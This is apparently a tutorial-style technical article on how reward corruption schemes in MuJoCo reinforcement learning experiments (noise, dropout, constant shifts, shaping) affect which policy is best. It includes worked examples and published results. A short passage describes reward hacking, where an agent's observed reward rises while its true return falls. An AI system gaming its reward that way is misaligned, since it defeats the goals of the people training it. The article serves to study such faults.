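# Ways of corrupting rewards in MuJoCo training, and what each one tests

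## MuJoCo rewards and the set-up of a corrupted-reward experiment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to pick actions that bring more reward. This relies on a correct reward, but in practice the reward is often wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) list several causes: sensors affected by temperature and lighting, human instructors who give conflicting feedback, and adversaries who tamper with the signal. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) describe a more basic problem, which is that the training reward is often an imperfect proxy for what people want because of limited data, human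 bias, modelling errors or a change in conditions after training.

To study such faults under controlled conditions, researchers take a task with a known reward (the true reward), alter that reward by a fixed rule (the corruption scheme), and train an agent on the result (the observed reward). They then score the agent on the true reward. The meaning of a good score depends on the corruption scheme. If the observed reward is noisy but still ranks behaviours as the true reward does, a good score shows that the agent tolerates noise. If the observed reward favours different behaviour even on average, the reward is misspecified, and an agent that learns well from it will learn the wrong behaviour.

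### The four tasks and their rewards

Much of this work uses simulated robots in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks in Gymnasium, the foundation's library of training environments. Of these, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher recur in the corruption studies. The table gives their version 5 defaults, from the foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Reacher* pages. "Effort" is the sum of the squared motor commands, each of which lies between −1 and 1.

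| Task | Robot | True reward per step | Length of a step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, 3 motors | 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × effort | 0.008 s | 1,000 steps, or a fall: torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | Two legs, 6 motors | 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × effort | 0.008 s | 1,000 steps, or a fall: torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by more than 1 radian |
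| HalfCheetah | Front and back leg, 6 motors | Forward speed − 0.1 × effort | 0.05 s | 1,000 steps |
| Reacher | Two-jointed arm, 2 motors | −(distance to target) − 0.1 × effort | 0.02 s | 50 steps |

Hopper's reward has all three terms of a typical locomotion task. If the torso moves forward 0.016 m in a 0.008 s step with each motor at half strength, the speed term is 0.016 / 0.008 = 2, the survival bonus is 1, and the control cost is 0.001 × 3 × 0.5² = 0.00075, so the reward is 2.99925. A HalfCheetah with the same speed and motor strength gets no survival bonus and has a control cost of 0.1 × 6 × 0.5² = 0.15, so its reward is 1.85. The control cost is therefore negligible on Hopper, where it is at most 0.003 a step, but matters on HalfCheetah, where it can reach 0.6.

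The same arithmetic helps interpret total scores. Moving forward one metre earns 125 points on Hopper and 20 on HalfCheetah, at any speed. A Hopper that balances on the spot for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points.

In Hopper and Walker2d, the episode ends early if the robot falls, while HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to the step limit. This difference matters in corruption experiments because the usual schemes change the reward but leave the termination rule intact. If Hopper's reward is replaced with a constant 1, the agent still has a reason to stay upright, since a longer episode collects more reward. The same constant reward teaches a HalfCheetah agent nothing. Early termination also changes which data the agent gathers. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) notes that good rewards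 are very rare in the early episodes of HalfCheetah and Reacher, where a badly placed robot keeps producing poor samples until the episode ends.

None of these robots closely resembles a real machine. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement dates the models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic. It also notes that hundreds if not thousands of papers rely on them and that the best algorithms now solve even the hardest. Because an agent with a clean reward does well, researchers can easily see the damage from a corrupted one.

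Rewards differ between versions, and version 5 corrected several reward errors. Reacher needs particular care because the older Gym documentation lists its control cost without a weight, in effect a weight of 1, while the current page gives 0.1. Published scores support a weight of 1 for version 2. At that weight, random commands lose an average of 2/3 of a point per step, or 33 points an episode. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) reports a score of −43.1 for a random policy. The other 10 points correspond to an average distance of 0.2 m from the target, which is plausible for so small an arm. At a weight of 0.1, the average distance would have to be about 0.8 m, which is implausible.

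### Policies, returns and PPO

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from states. In these tasks it is a neural network that takes in positions and velocities and puts out motor commands. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Training usually aims at a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. Liu and colleagues define it for a policy π and a reward function r as an average over episodes:

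J(π, r) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The return J depends on the reward function, so each policy has two returns, one under the true reward and one under the observed reward. Ranking all policies by each return gives two policy orderings, and the observed reward is misspecified if they disagree. The papers normally report scores as undiscounted totals per episode.

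The value function V(s) is the discounted return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its present policy. Most of the studies train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a learned estimate of V as a yardstick. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, 4,000 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, and estimates for each action an advantage A: how much better things went than V predicted. In its simplest, one-step form,

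A = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Writing ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximizes the batch average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. At the common setting ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely, so a single batch can move the policy only so far.

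Training uses the observed reward twice, to compute the advantage and to compute the target from which the network learns V. Independent noise of variance σ² on the reward adds σ² to the variance of the one-step advantage. A constant error in favour of some action shifts the advantage without adding variance, so a larger batch does not average it away.

### The experiment, step by step

In the Hopper step above, the simulator moves the robot and computes the true reward, 2.99925. A wrapper, which is a layer of code between the simulator and the agent, then applies the corruption scheme. If the scheme adds Gaussian noise and the draw is −0.4, the agent receives 2.59925, and PPO trains on that number. The experimenter logs the true reward separately and, after about a million steps, reports the trained policy's true return. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with another random seed,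 which changes the network's initial weights, the robot's starting positions and the noise.

The number of seeds matters because scores vary widely between runs. Chen and colleagues used 50 seeds per setting for confusion matrices and 20 for Gaussian and uniform noise. With 20 seeds, their standard errors on HalfCheetah were still about 170 to 255 points, on scores mostly between 1,500 and 3,100. That implies a standard deviation between single runs of roughly 800 to 1,100 points. Romoff and colleagues used 10 seeds.

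A score under corrupted rewards also needs baselines for comparison. The natural ceiling is the score of the same algorithm trained on the clean reward, and the floor is the score of a random policy, which Romoff and colleagues report as 17 on Hopper, 1.5 on Walker2d and −272 on HalfCheetah. The ceiling has to come from the same paper as the corrupted-reward score, because clean-reward scores differ between studies. On HalfCheetah, PPO with a clean reward reached 1,392 in Romoff and colleagues' one-million-step runs and 2,621 in Chen and colleagues' two-million-step runs. A raw score of 1,300 would therefore be close to the clean-reward score in the first study but about half of it in the second.

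Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, plot the observed return beside the true return and also train an oracle agent on the true reward. The true return alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to learn or learned the wrong task. Both returns stay low if the agent failed to learn, whereas in reward hacking the observed return rises while the true return falls.

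Reward noise does not always harm training. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the same kind of wrapper in five MuJoCo tasks to encourage exploration, and Chen and colleagues found that mild reward noise seemed to help PPO on Hopper. A method that scores as well under light noise as it does with clean rewards may therefore not be filtering out the noise.

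### Where the corruption enters

An experimenter can spoil the reward at four points, and the same error has different effects at each.

The earliest point at which the reward can be corrupted is the sensor reading used to compute it. Speed is the change in position divided by the length of a time step, so an error of 1 mm in one position reading shifts the reward by 0.125 on Hopper and by 0.02 on HalfCheetah. Real sensors also fail in particular circumstances. Opryshko and colleagues imitate a failing optical-flow sensor (a camera that estimates speed from the movement of the image) on HalfCheetah by adding a false bonus when the front of the body is low and the speed is high.

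The separate terms of the reward can also be corrupted. Gymnasium exposes their weights as settings, so setting the control-cost weight to zero removes the penalty for effort from HalfCheetah's reward. Most schemes, however, change the total reward after the terms have been added, so they can't corrupt the speed or effort term separately.

The last point where the reward can be corrupted is after reward normalization, a rescaling that many training programs apply before the agent learns. Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that most reinforcement learning methods rely heavily on well-normalized rewards. One common recipe, set out in a code file on reward scaling adapted from OpenAI's software, keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards, G ← γG + r, and divides each reward by the standard deviation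 of G. The recipe does not subtract the mean, and leaving the mean in is essential for tasks with early termination. If a Hopper earns 3 points per step and 3 are subtracted from each step, it gains nothing by staying upright.

Whether noise is added before or after this division can decide the result. If the standard deviation of G is 40, a HalfCheetah reward of 2 becomes 0.05. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4 shrinks to σ = 0.01 if added before the division, a fifth of the reward, but stays at 0.4 if added afterwards, eight times the reward. A scheme that only cuts every reward to a tenth has no effect if normalization follows it.

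The error figures of Romoff and colleagues imply that they added noise after scaling the rewards. When a scheme replaces a reward with zero with probability 0.9, the mean squared difference between true and observed reward must equal 0.9 times the mean squared true reward. They report a difference of 0.002 for HalfCheetah, which puts the typical reward near 0.05; their other dropout levels give values up to 0.07. A raw return of 1,392 over 1,000 steps would mean about 1.4 per step. The effect of a given noise level depends on the reward scale at the point where the noise enters, so this probably explains much of the disagreement between two HalfCheetah results. Noise of σ = 0.4 took Romoff and colleagues' PPO agent down to −131, while Chen and colleagues applied σ = 2 and still measured 2,453.

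### The schemes and the faults they stand for

In the table, r is the true reward and r′ is the observed reward. The right-hand column lists the faults that the named researchers meant the formulas to model. Whether a formula actually behaves like its fault depends on the policy ordering.

| Scheme | Observed reward | Fault it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | r′ = r + a draw from N(0, σ²) | Sensor noise, or a learned reward that takes the form of a distribution (Romoff and colleagues) |
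| Uniform replacement | With probability ε, r′ = a draw from [−1, 1]; otherwise r′ = r | Misspecification or sensor noise (Romoff and colleagues) |
| Uniform replacement over the task's reward range | As above, with the draw from [r_min, r_max] | Adversary, sensor error or subjective human feedback (Chen and colleagues, of perturbed rewards in general) |
| Dropout | With probability ε, r′ = 0; otherwise r′ = r | Lost signal, or a human trainer who rewards only some steps (Romoff and colleagues) |
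| Confusion matrix, discrete rewards | Level R_j becomes level R_k with probability c_jk | Noisy sensors, disagreeing instructors, adversaries (Wang and colleagues) |
| Confusion matrix, continuous rewards | Divide the range into bins of width ℓ; draw a new bin y′ from the matrix row for the true bin y; r′ = r + ℓ(y′ − y) | Adversary, sensor error or subjective human feedback (Chen and colleagues) |
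| Sign flip | With probability p, r′ = −r; otherwise r′ = r | An adversary who reverses the reward through the sensors (Wang and colleagues) |
| Delay | r′ = 0 on most steps; every k-th step pays the sum of the last k rewards | Rewards that reach the robot late (Romoff and colleagues, who let dropout stand for this) |
| State-dependent bonus | r′ = r + b in certain states, otherwise r′ = r | Sensor failure or reward tampering (Opryshko and colleagues) |
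| Omitted term | r′ = r with the weight of one term set to zero | An imperfect proxy for the desired objective (Liu and colleagues, of misspecification in general) |

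## When a corrupted reward changes which behaviour is best

The formula of a corruption scheme rarely shows at a glance whether the scheme changes the policy ordering. A short calculation usually settles it.

### The averaged-reward test

A corruption scheme tests noise tolerance if its average observed reward ranks policies in the same order as the true reward r. This average, r̄(s, a, s′), is over the scheme's randomness for each state s, action a and next state s′. If r̄ ranks policies differently, the reward is misspecified, regardless of how much noise the scheme also adds.

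Averaging is legitimate because a return is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

J(π, r′) = E[r′₀ + γr′₁ + γ²r′₂ + …] = E[r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + γ²r̄₂ + …] = J(π, r̄)

This holds only if the corruption does not affect the robot's motion or the termination rule, and the policy chooses actions from the state and not from past rewards. The usual wrapper meets both conditions. The noise need not be independent from step to step. For example, an offset with mean zero, drawn once per episode and added to every reward in it, also averages out. When the corrupted reward depends on earlier steps, as it does with delay, a transition has no single mean reward r̄, so one has to average the returns of whole episodes instead.

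Take a scheme that replaces the reward, with probability ε, by a random draw with mean m. Its average is

r̄ = (1 − ε)r + εm

which is the true reward shrunk by a constant factor and shifted by a constant. Many schemes reduce to this form. Chen and colleagues assume that the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward, and under that assumption r̄ is a function of r that one can draw as a graph. A straight rising line means scaling plus a constant. A curve is more dangerous, even one that always rises. Suppose one HalfCheetah policy moves in bursts, earning 4 on half its steps and 0 on the rest, while another earns a steady 1.5. The bursts win on the true reward, 2 to 1.5 per step. If r̄ is the square root of r, the steady policy wins, 1.22 to 1.

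The agent cannot run this test on its own rewards. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee good results from corrupted rewards alone.

### Scaling and potential-based shaping

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k multiplies every return by k, so the ranking of policies does not change. The numerical size of a change to the reward is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank all policies the same way, while a reward scaled down to nearly zero is almost equal to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite order.

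Potential-based shaping is a less obvious harmless change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the original account. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds to each step's reward the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moves to states of higher potential generally earn a bonus, and moves back cost one. To see why the ordering survives, add up the discounted terms over an episode of T steps. The potential of each intermediate state enters twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, and the two cancel. Only the ends remain:

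F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has potential zero, the discounted shaping bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The total is the same for an episode that never ends, provided Φ is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still carry a positive bonus. Even so, no policy can raise its return by repeating the loop to collect these bonuses.

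*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) examined tasks that end, and Bahrpeyma credits it with showing that breaking the condition on the final state changes the solution the agent converges to. Hopper illustrates this. Its speed term equals 125 times the change in position, so without discounting it has the form of a shaping term with Φ = 125 × position. Suppose an experimenter adds this term to the reward a second time. If the final potential is set to zero, the last step cancels everything the extra term has added, and the ordering of behaviours stays the same. If the final potential keeps its value, a robot that has covered 6.4 m ends up with 800 extra points, and the experimenter has doubled the weight on speed.

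Ng and colleagues also proved that, among terms added to the reward of each transition, only shaping terms are safe in every possible environment. Other terms may also be safe in a particular environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an added term preserves the ordering of policies for any original reward exactly when all policies collect the same expected return from the term alone.

Skalse and colleagues, citing a proof by Skalse and Abate, list every harmless change for tasks with finitely many states and actions. In these tasks, two rewards order policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and changes that preserve the reward's average over next states for each state and action. (They also cite a theorem that two rewards with different orderings must strictly reverse some pair of policies, unless one of the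 rewards rates all policies equal.) MuJoCo states are continuous, so the "only if" half does not automatically carry over, but the "if" half follows from the sums above. Liu and colleagues use the same fact in their 2026 experiments, removing differences due to shaping before they search for the worst plausible reward.

### Adding a constant

A constant b added to every reward adds bT to the undiscounted return of an episode of T steps. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, T is fixed, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. On Hopper and Walker2d, T is shorter if the robot falls, so a positive b favours policies that stay up longer and a negative b favours policies that fall sooner.

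The literature often passes over this. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, state that replacing r by kr + b, with k positive and any b, does not change the optimal policy. Chen and colleagues likewise give a positive affine change, which is the same formula, as an example of a perturbation that leaves the optimal policy alone. The derivation by Sun and colleagues adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every action. That is the discounted sum of b over infinitely many steps, so it presupposes that no episode ever ends. Over T steps the sum is

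b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which still depends on T. At γ = 0.99, a constant of 1 is worth 18 points to a robot that falls after 20 steps, 98 to one that falls after 400, and almost exactly 100 to one that lasts the full 1,000. Discounting thus hides the difference between long episodes but not between short and long ones, and the constant matters most early in training, when the robot falls within a few dozen steps.

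The missing condition is that the potential must be zero in final states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding a constant c to each reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), because γΦ − Φ is then c. But since the potential has to be zero at the end, the last step must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot would have to receive 100 points when it falls, to make up for the constant it would have earned on later steps. A wrapper that adds 1 to each reward adds only 1 on that step.

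*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports training a Walker2D robot in PyBullet, another physics engine, with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance and never stepped forward. With no bonus, it tended to fall forward. When all policies were scored without the bonus, training with a bonus of 1 gave by far the best scores.

When rewards are mostly negative, an agent can get a higher total by ending the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple example with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Changing the reward from +1 to −1 per step changes the best behaviour from staying to leaving. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same problem for a simulated pendulum, where combining costs with early termination favours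 ending the episode, and says earlier work had not stressed the danger enough. It lists two remedies, a bonus for every step survived or a penalty at termination. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, still uses the bonus, adding a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total positive.

A reward can also gain an unwanted constant by accident, as when an agent trains on a function learned from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to such a function does not change how well it fits the data, so the data leave the constant arbitrary. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that if episodes vary in length, this constant can determine whether termination is desirable. One fix is to treat every finished episode as continuing forever in a state that gives zero reward.

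The size of the penalty for falling is part of the objective, even when the reward per step is unchanged. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained agents on the usual episodic tasks and on continuing versions, where the robot loses 10 points for a fall, then starts again and keeps collecting rewards. They ran both kinds of policy in the continuing version for 10,000 steps. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with arms, the algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) fell 164 times after continuing training and 1.4 times after episodic training, yet the policy that fell more often earned more, 8.01 points per step against 6.16. By contrast, PPO on Walker2d earned less after continuing training, 4.52 points per step against 5.14. Wan and colleagues state that shifting all rewards in an episodic task changes the underlying problem.

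### Two policies on Hopper

Suppose a Hopper agent can choose between two policies. Policy A hops forward at 2 m/s, earns 3 points a step and falls after 400 steps. Policy B stands still and earns the survival bonus of 1 point a step for the full 1,000 steps. If we ignore the tiny control cost and any discounting, the averaged-reward test gives the following:

| Corruption scheme | Average per step, A | Average per step, B | Return of A | Return of B |
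|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Zero-mean noise | 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 40% of rewards replaced by draws from [−1, 1] | 1.8 | 0.6 | 720 | 600 |
| 40% of rewards replaced by draws from [−2, 6] | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1,040 | 1,400 |
| Survival bonus only | 1 | 1 | 400 | 1,000 |

Adding zero-mean noise changes neither average. Replacing 40% of the rewards with draws from [−1, 1], which also have mean zero, only scales both averages to 60%, so hopping still beats standing. Draws from [−2, 6] have a mean of 2, so they add an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to each step. The standing robot receives that 0.8 on 600 more steps, which puts its total above the hopping robot's. Keeping only the survival bonus also reverses the order, even though it adds no noise.

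The two replacement schemes differ only in the mean of their draws. Adding a constant b to every reward puts B ahead when 1,000(1 + b) exceeds 400(3 + b), which happens when b exceeds 1/3. Apart from the harmless shrinking, replacement is equivalent to adding a constant of εm/(1 − ε), and this constant is 1.33 for the draws from [−2, 6]. Those draws would reverse the order even if they replaced only slightly more than one reward in seven. On HalfCheetah, the same scheme adds 800 points to every policy's return, so the order does not change.

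Which policy is best also depends on the discount factor, so any verdict has to state it. With draws from [−2, 6] and γ = 0.99, policy A has a discounted return of 255 and policy B has 140, so the reversal disappears. At γ = 0.999 the returns are about 857 and 885, and B is ahead again. Under the survival-only reward, B is ahead at both discount factors, but by less than 2% at γ = 0.99.

### Limits of the test

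The test identifies the best policy under the observed reward, but training may never find that policy. Zero-mean noise passes the test on every task, yet it pushed PPO's score below zero in Romoff and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs. A low score after training therefore does not prove that a scheme changed the ordering of policies.

Adding a constant to every reward can do similar damage even where it is harmless in theory. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in their continuing tasks, where episodes never end and a constant cannot change how policies rank. After 3 million steps, PPO's lead over a random policy was 70% smaller on HalfCheetah, 44% smaller on Walker2d and 28% smaller on Hopper than without the added constant. At γ = 0.99, the extra 100 per step raises the value of every state by 10,000, and a network's errors in approximating such large values can hide the small differences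 between states that should guide the policy. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed the damage, but in an episodic task the same subtraction could change how policies rank.

Shaping has a similar problem. Müller and Kudenko guided an agent in a 25-by-25 grid with a potential equal to the true value of each state, which should be ideal. The agent converged fast when its initial value estimates were all zero, but when they were all −1 or all 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

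Changing the ordering can also help. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a method that perturbs the weights of a linear policy and moves them in the directions that score well. With the survival bonus in place, the method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so the paper subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for scoring. This changes the ordering, because a robot that hops at 0.5 m/s for 1,000 steps beats policy A by 1,500 to 1,200 with the bonus and loses by 500 to 800 without it. Even so, the method reached 3,047 on Hopper within a million steps, against roughly 2,300 for PPO. In the PyBullet experiment, agents trained without a bonus had exactly the reward used for scoring, yet they did worse than agents trained with a bonus of 1. Removing the bonus helped one learner and hurt another, and neither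 result could have been predicted from the ordering alone.

The test also assumes that the learner works with average rewards. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, and *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* states that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Clipping and noise together can reverse the ranking of two policies when neither would alone. Suppose the noise adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability, and the program then clips the result to [−4, 4]. Policy A's reward of 3 becomes 0 or 6, and clipping cuts the 6 to 4, so its average falls to 2. Policy B's reward of 1 becomes −2 or 4, both within the range, so its average stays at 1. The returns are now 800 for A and 1,000 for B. For a learner that clips rewards, the test should therefore use the average reward after clipping.

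Whether a corruption changes which policy is best is a poor guide to its harm when two policies earn nearly the same return. Suppose two policies both last 1,000 steps and differ by 10 points. Gaussian noise with σ = 2 on each reward preserves their order on average, but the difference between two single episodes then has a standard deviation of about 89 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 320 episodes of each policy, or 640,000 steps in total, which is most of a typical million-step training run. A trivial bias, on the other hand, can change the order. Adding 0.01 to each reward puts a policy that earns 1,195 in 1,000 steps ahead of one that earns 1,200 in 400, though choosing the wrong policy loses only 5 points.

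A yes-or-no verdict therefore needs to come with a measure of the loss. Skalse and colleagues construct one by removing the differences due to shaping and next-state averages, rescaling both rewards to a standard size and measuring the distance between them. They prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the most true return an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong reward. In a small example, one can compute the loss directly. An agent that picks B over A loses 200 of 1,200 points, or 17%.

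## Gaussian noise, uniform replacement and dropout

The simplest corruption schemes change the reward at random, regardless of what the robot does. In their usual forms, Gaussian noise, uniform replacement and dropout all pass the averaged-reward test, so a low score under them means the agent failed to learn from noisy data, not that it learned the wrong task. Published results on PPO's tolerance to noise differ by thousands of points, and much of the difference probably comes from the size of the noise relative to the reward.

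### Mean and variance

Gaussian noise adds a draw with mean zero and variance σ² to each reward r. Uniform replacement and dropout swap r, with probability ε, for a substitute, which is a random draw (usually from [−1, 1]) or zero. If the substitute has mean m and variance v, the observed reward has mean (1 − ε)r + εm and variance

ε(1 − ε)(r − m)² + εv

The first term comes from uncertainty about whether the reward is replaced, and the second from the randomness of the replacement value. A uniform draw from an interval of width w has variance w²/12, which is 1/3 for [−1, 1].

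| Scheme | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error against r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | r | σ² | σ² |
| Uniform replacement, [−1, 1] | (1 − ε)r | ε(1 − ε)r² + ε/3 | ε(r² + 1/3) |
| Uniform replacement, midpoint m and width w | (1 − ε)r + εm | ε(1 − ε)(r − m)² + εw²/12 | ε((r − m)² + w²/12) |
| Dropout | (1 − ε)r | ε(1 − ε)r² | εr² |

Except for uniform replacement from a range not centered on zero, these schemes either leave the mean reward unchanged or shrink it by a constant factor, so they preserve the ordering of policies. Romoff and colleagues make this argument for dropout, but it applies equally to their uniform replacement. They suggest that uniform replacement could correspond to misspecification, but it does not in the sense that matters here, because the ordering of policies stays the same.

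The schemes can be compared by their relative noise, which is the standard deviation of the observed reward divided by its mean. On a Hopper step with a reward of 3, the relative noise is 0.13 for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4, 0.84 for uniform replacement at ε = 0.4, and 3 for dropout at ε = 0.9. If normalization shrinks the reward to 0.07 before the corruption, the figures become 5.7, 8.7 and 3. Dropout therefore has the highest relative noise of the three on the large reward and the lowest on the small one, because its relative noise is √(ε/(1 − ε)) at any reward scale, while that of the other two grows as the reward shrinks.

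PPO largely cancels the reduction in mean reward. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), the standard code subtracts the mean from the advantages in each minibatch and divides them by their standard deviation. Cutting every reward to a tenth therefore makes little difference once the value network has adjusted. Normalization does not remove noise. If real differences between actions give the advantages a standard deviation of s, and independent noise adds variation with standard deviation n, normalization divides the useful part, which comes from the real differences, by √(s² + n²) instead of s. When n is six times s, the useful part of the update falls to 16% of its clean size, and the rest pushes the policy in random directions.

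The standard code also uses generalized advantage estimation, which sums one-step advantages from the current step onward, multiplying the weight by γλ at each step. At the usual settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, independent noise with standard deviation σ on each reward produces noise with a standard deviation of about 2.9σ in the advantage.

### Romoff and colleagues' experiment and the reward estimator

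In 2018 Romoff and colleagues tested all three schemes on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher. They trained each agent for a million steps, with ten seeds per setting, and averaged the return over the last 100 episodes. They tried plain PPO, a version whose value network predicted the reward as a side task, and a version that trained on an estimated reward.

The estimator is a separate neural network, R̂(s, a, s′), that predicts the reward from the state, action and next state. Training minimizes the squared difference between its output and the observed reward, and PPO's updates then use that output in place of the observed reward. Minimizing squared error fits the mean of noisy targets, so the output approaches the averaged reward r̄ as data accumulate. The estimator can filter out noise, but it reproduces any bias in the observed reward, so it does not protect against misspecification.

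The variance argument is easiest to see in a small task where the same transition recurs. If the agent has seen a transition N times and uses the average of the N rewards, the variance of the reward falls to 1/N of its former value. With σ = 0.4 and N = 25, the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.08. The learning target also includes the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′), and its variance changes by

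−(1 − 1/N) × (Var[r] + 2 Cov[r, γV(s′)])

This reduces variance unless the reward and the next state's value have a strongly negative covariance. Independent noise on the reward raises the variance without changing the covariance. Romoff and colleagues first tested the estimator on a five-state chain that gave each reward only half the time, and it kept value estimates accurate at higher learning rates.

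MuJoCo states almost never repeat, so the network has to pool similar transitions instead of averaging identical ones. A badly initialized estimator occasionally made training diverge, so the researchers mixed in the observed reward and phased it out over the first 100 of roughly 500 updates.

In the table below, each cell gives the return of plain PPO, followed by that of PPO with the estimator.

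| Corruption | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,855 / 1,832 | 2,341 / 2,456 | 1,392 / 1,245 | −6.5 / −7.1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 1,690 / 1,882 | 1,412 / 2,310 | 977 / 1,461 | −17.3 / −14.4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 1,171 / 1,791 | 678 / 1,753 | 339 / 1,044 | −22.4 / −19.0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 1,420 / 1,566 | 393 / 1,498 | 122 / 673 | −26.3 / −21.2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.4 | 844 / 1,580 | 400 / 1,000 | −131 / 563 | −29.1 / −25.7 |
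| Uniform, ε = 0.1 | 1,580 / 2,093 | 720 / 2,020 | 293 / 1,128 | −21.7 / −18.3 |
| Uniform, ε = 0.2 | 1,304 / 1,952 | 430 / 884 | 55 / 813 | −26.2 / −22.0 |
| Uniform, ε = 0.3 | 1,085 / 1,307 | 350 / 789 | −164 / 584 | −31.3 / −27.4 |
| Uniform, ε = 0.4 | 560 / 1,578 | 287 / 431 | −432 / 368 | −38.0 / −35.7 |
| Dropout, ε = 0.6 | 1,675 / 1,946 | 1,692 / 2,258 | 1,613 / 1,379 | −8.4 / −11.8 |
| Dropout, ε = 0.7 | 1,884 / 1,790 | 1,358 / 2,291 | 1,232 / 1,077 | −8.5 / −14.2 |
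| Dropout, ε = 0.8 | 1,721 / 1,756 | 1,655 / 2,187 | 1,293 / 1,283 | −10.8 / −16.7 |
| Dropout, ε = 0.9 | 1,024 / 1,754 | 680 / 2,228 | 1,239 / 1,148 | −15.6 / −25.2 |
| Dropout, ε = 0.95 | 1,032 / 1,863 | 601 / 1,384 | 98 / 593 | −53.3 / −44.3 |

Under Gaussian noise and uniform replacement, PPO's score collapsed on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the estimator recovered much of the lost score. Dropout hurt PPO far less. On HalfCheetah, PPO still scored 1,239 with 90% of rewards missing and failed only at 95%. On Reacher, the estimator did worse than plain PPO at every dropout level except the highest, which Romoff and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between zero and non-zero targets in the estimator's data.

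The side task did not help on HalfCheetah at σ = 0.4, where help was most needed. PPO scored −150 with it and −131 without it, so the gain came from replacing the noisy reward and not just from learning to predict it. Small differences in the table are unreliable. On Hopper, for example, PPO scored about 250 points more at σ = 0.3 than at σ = 0.2, which is hard to explain except by chance.

Romoff and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games with another algorithm, A2C (advantage actor-critic), using three seeds. In Breakout, noise of σ = 0.4 cut the score from 252 to 7, but with the estimator the score at the same noise level was 210.

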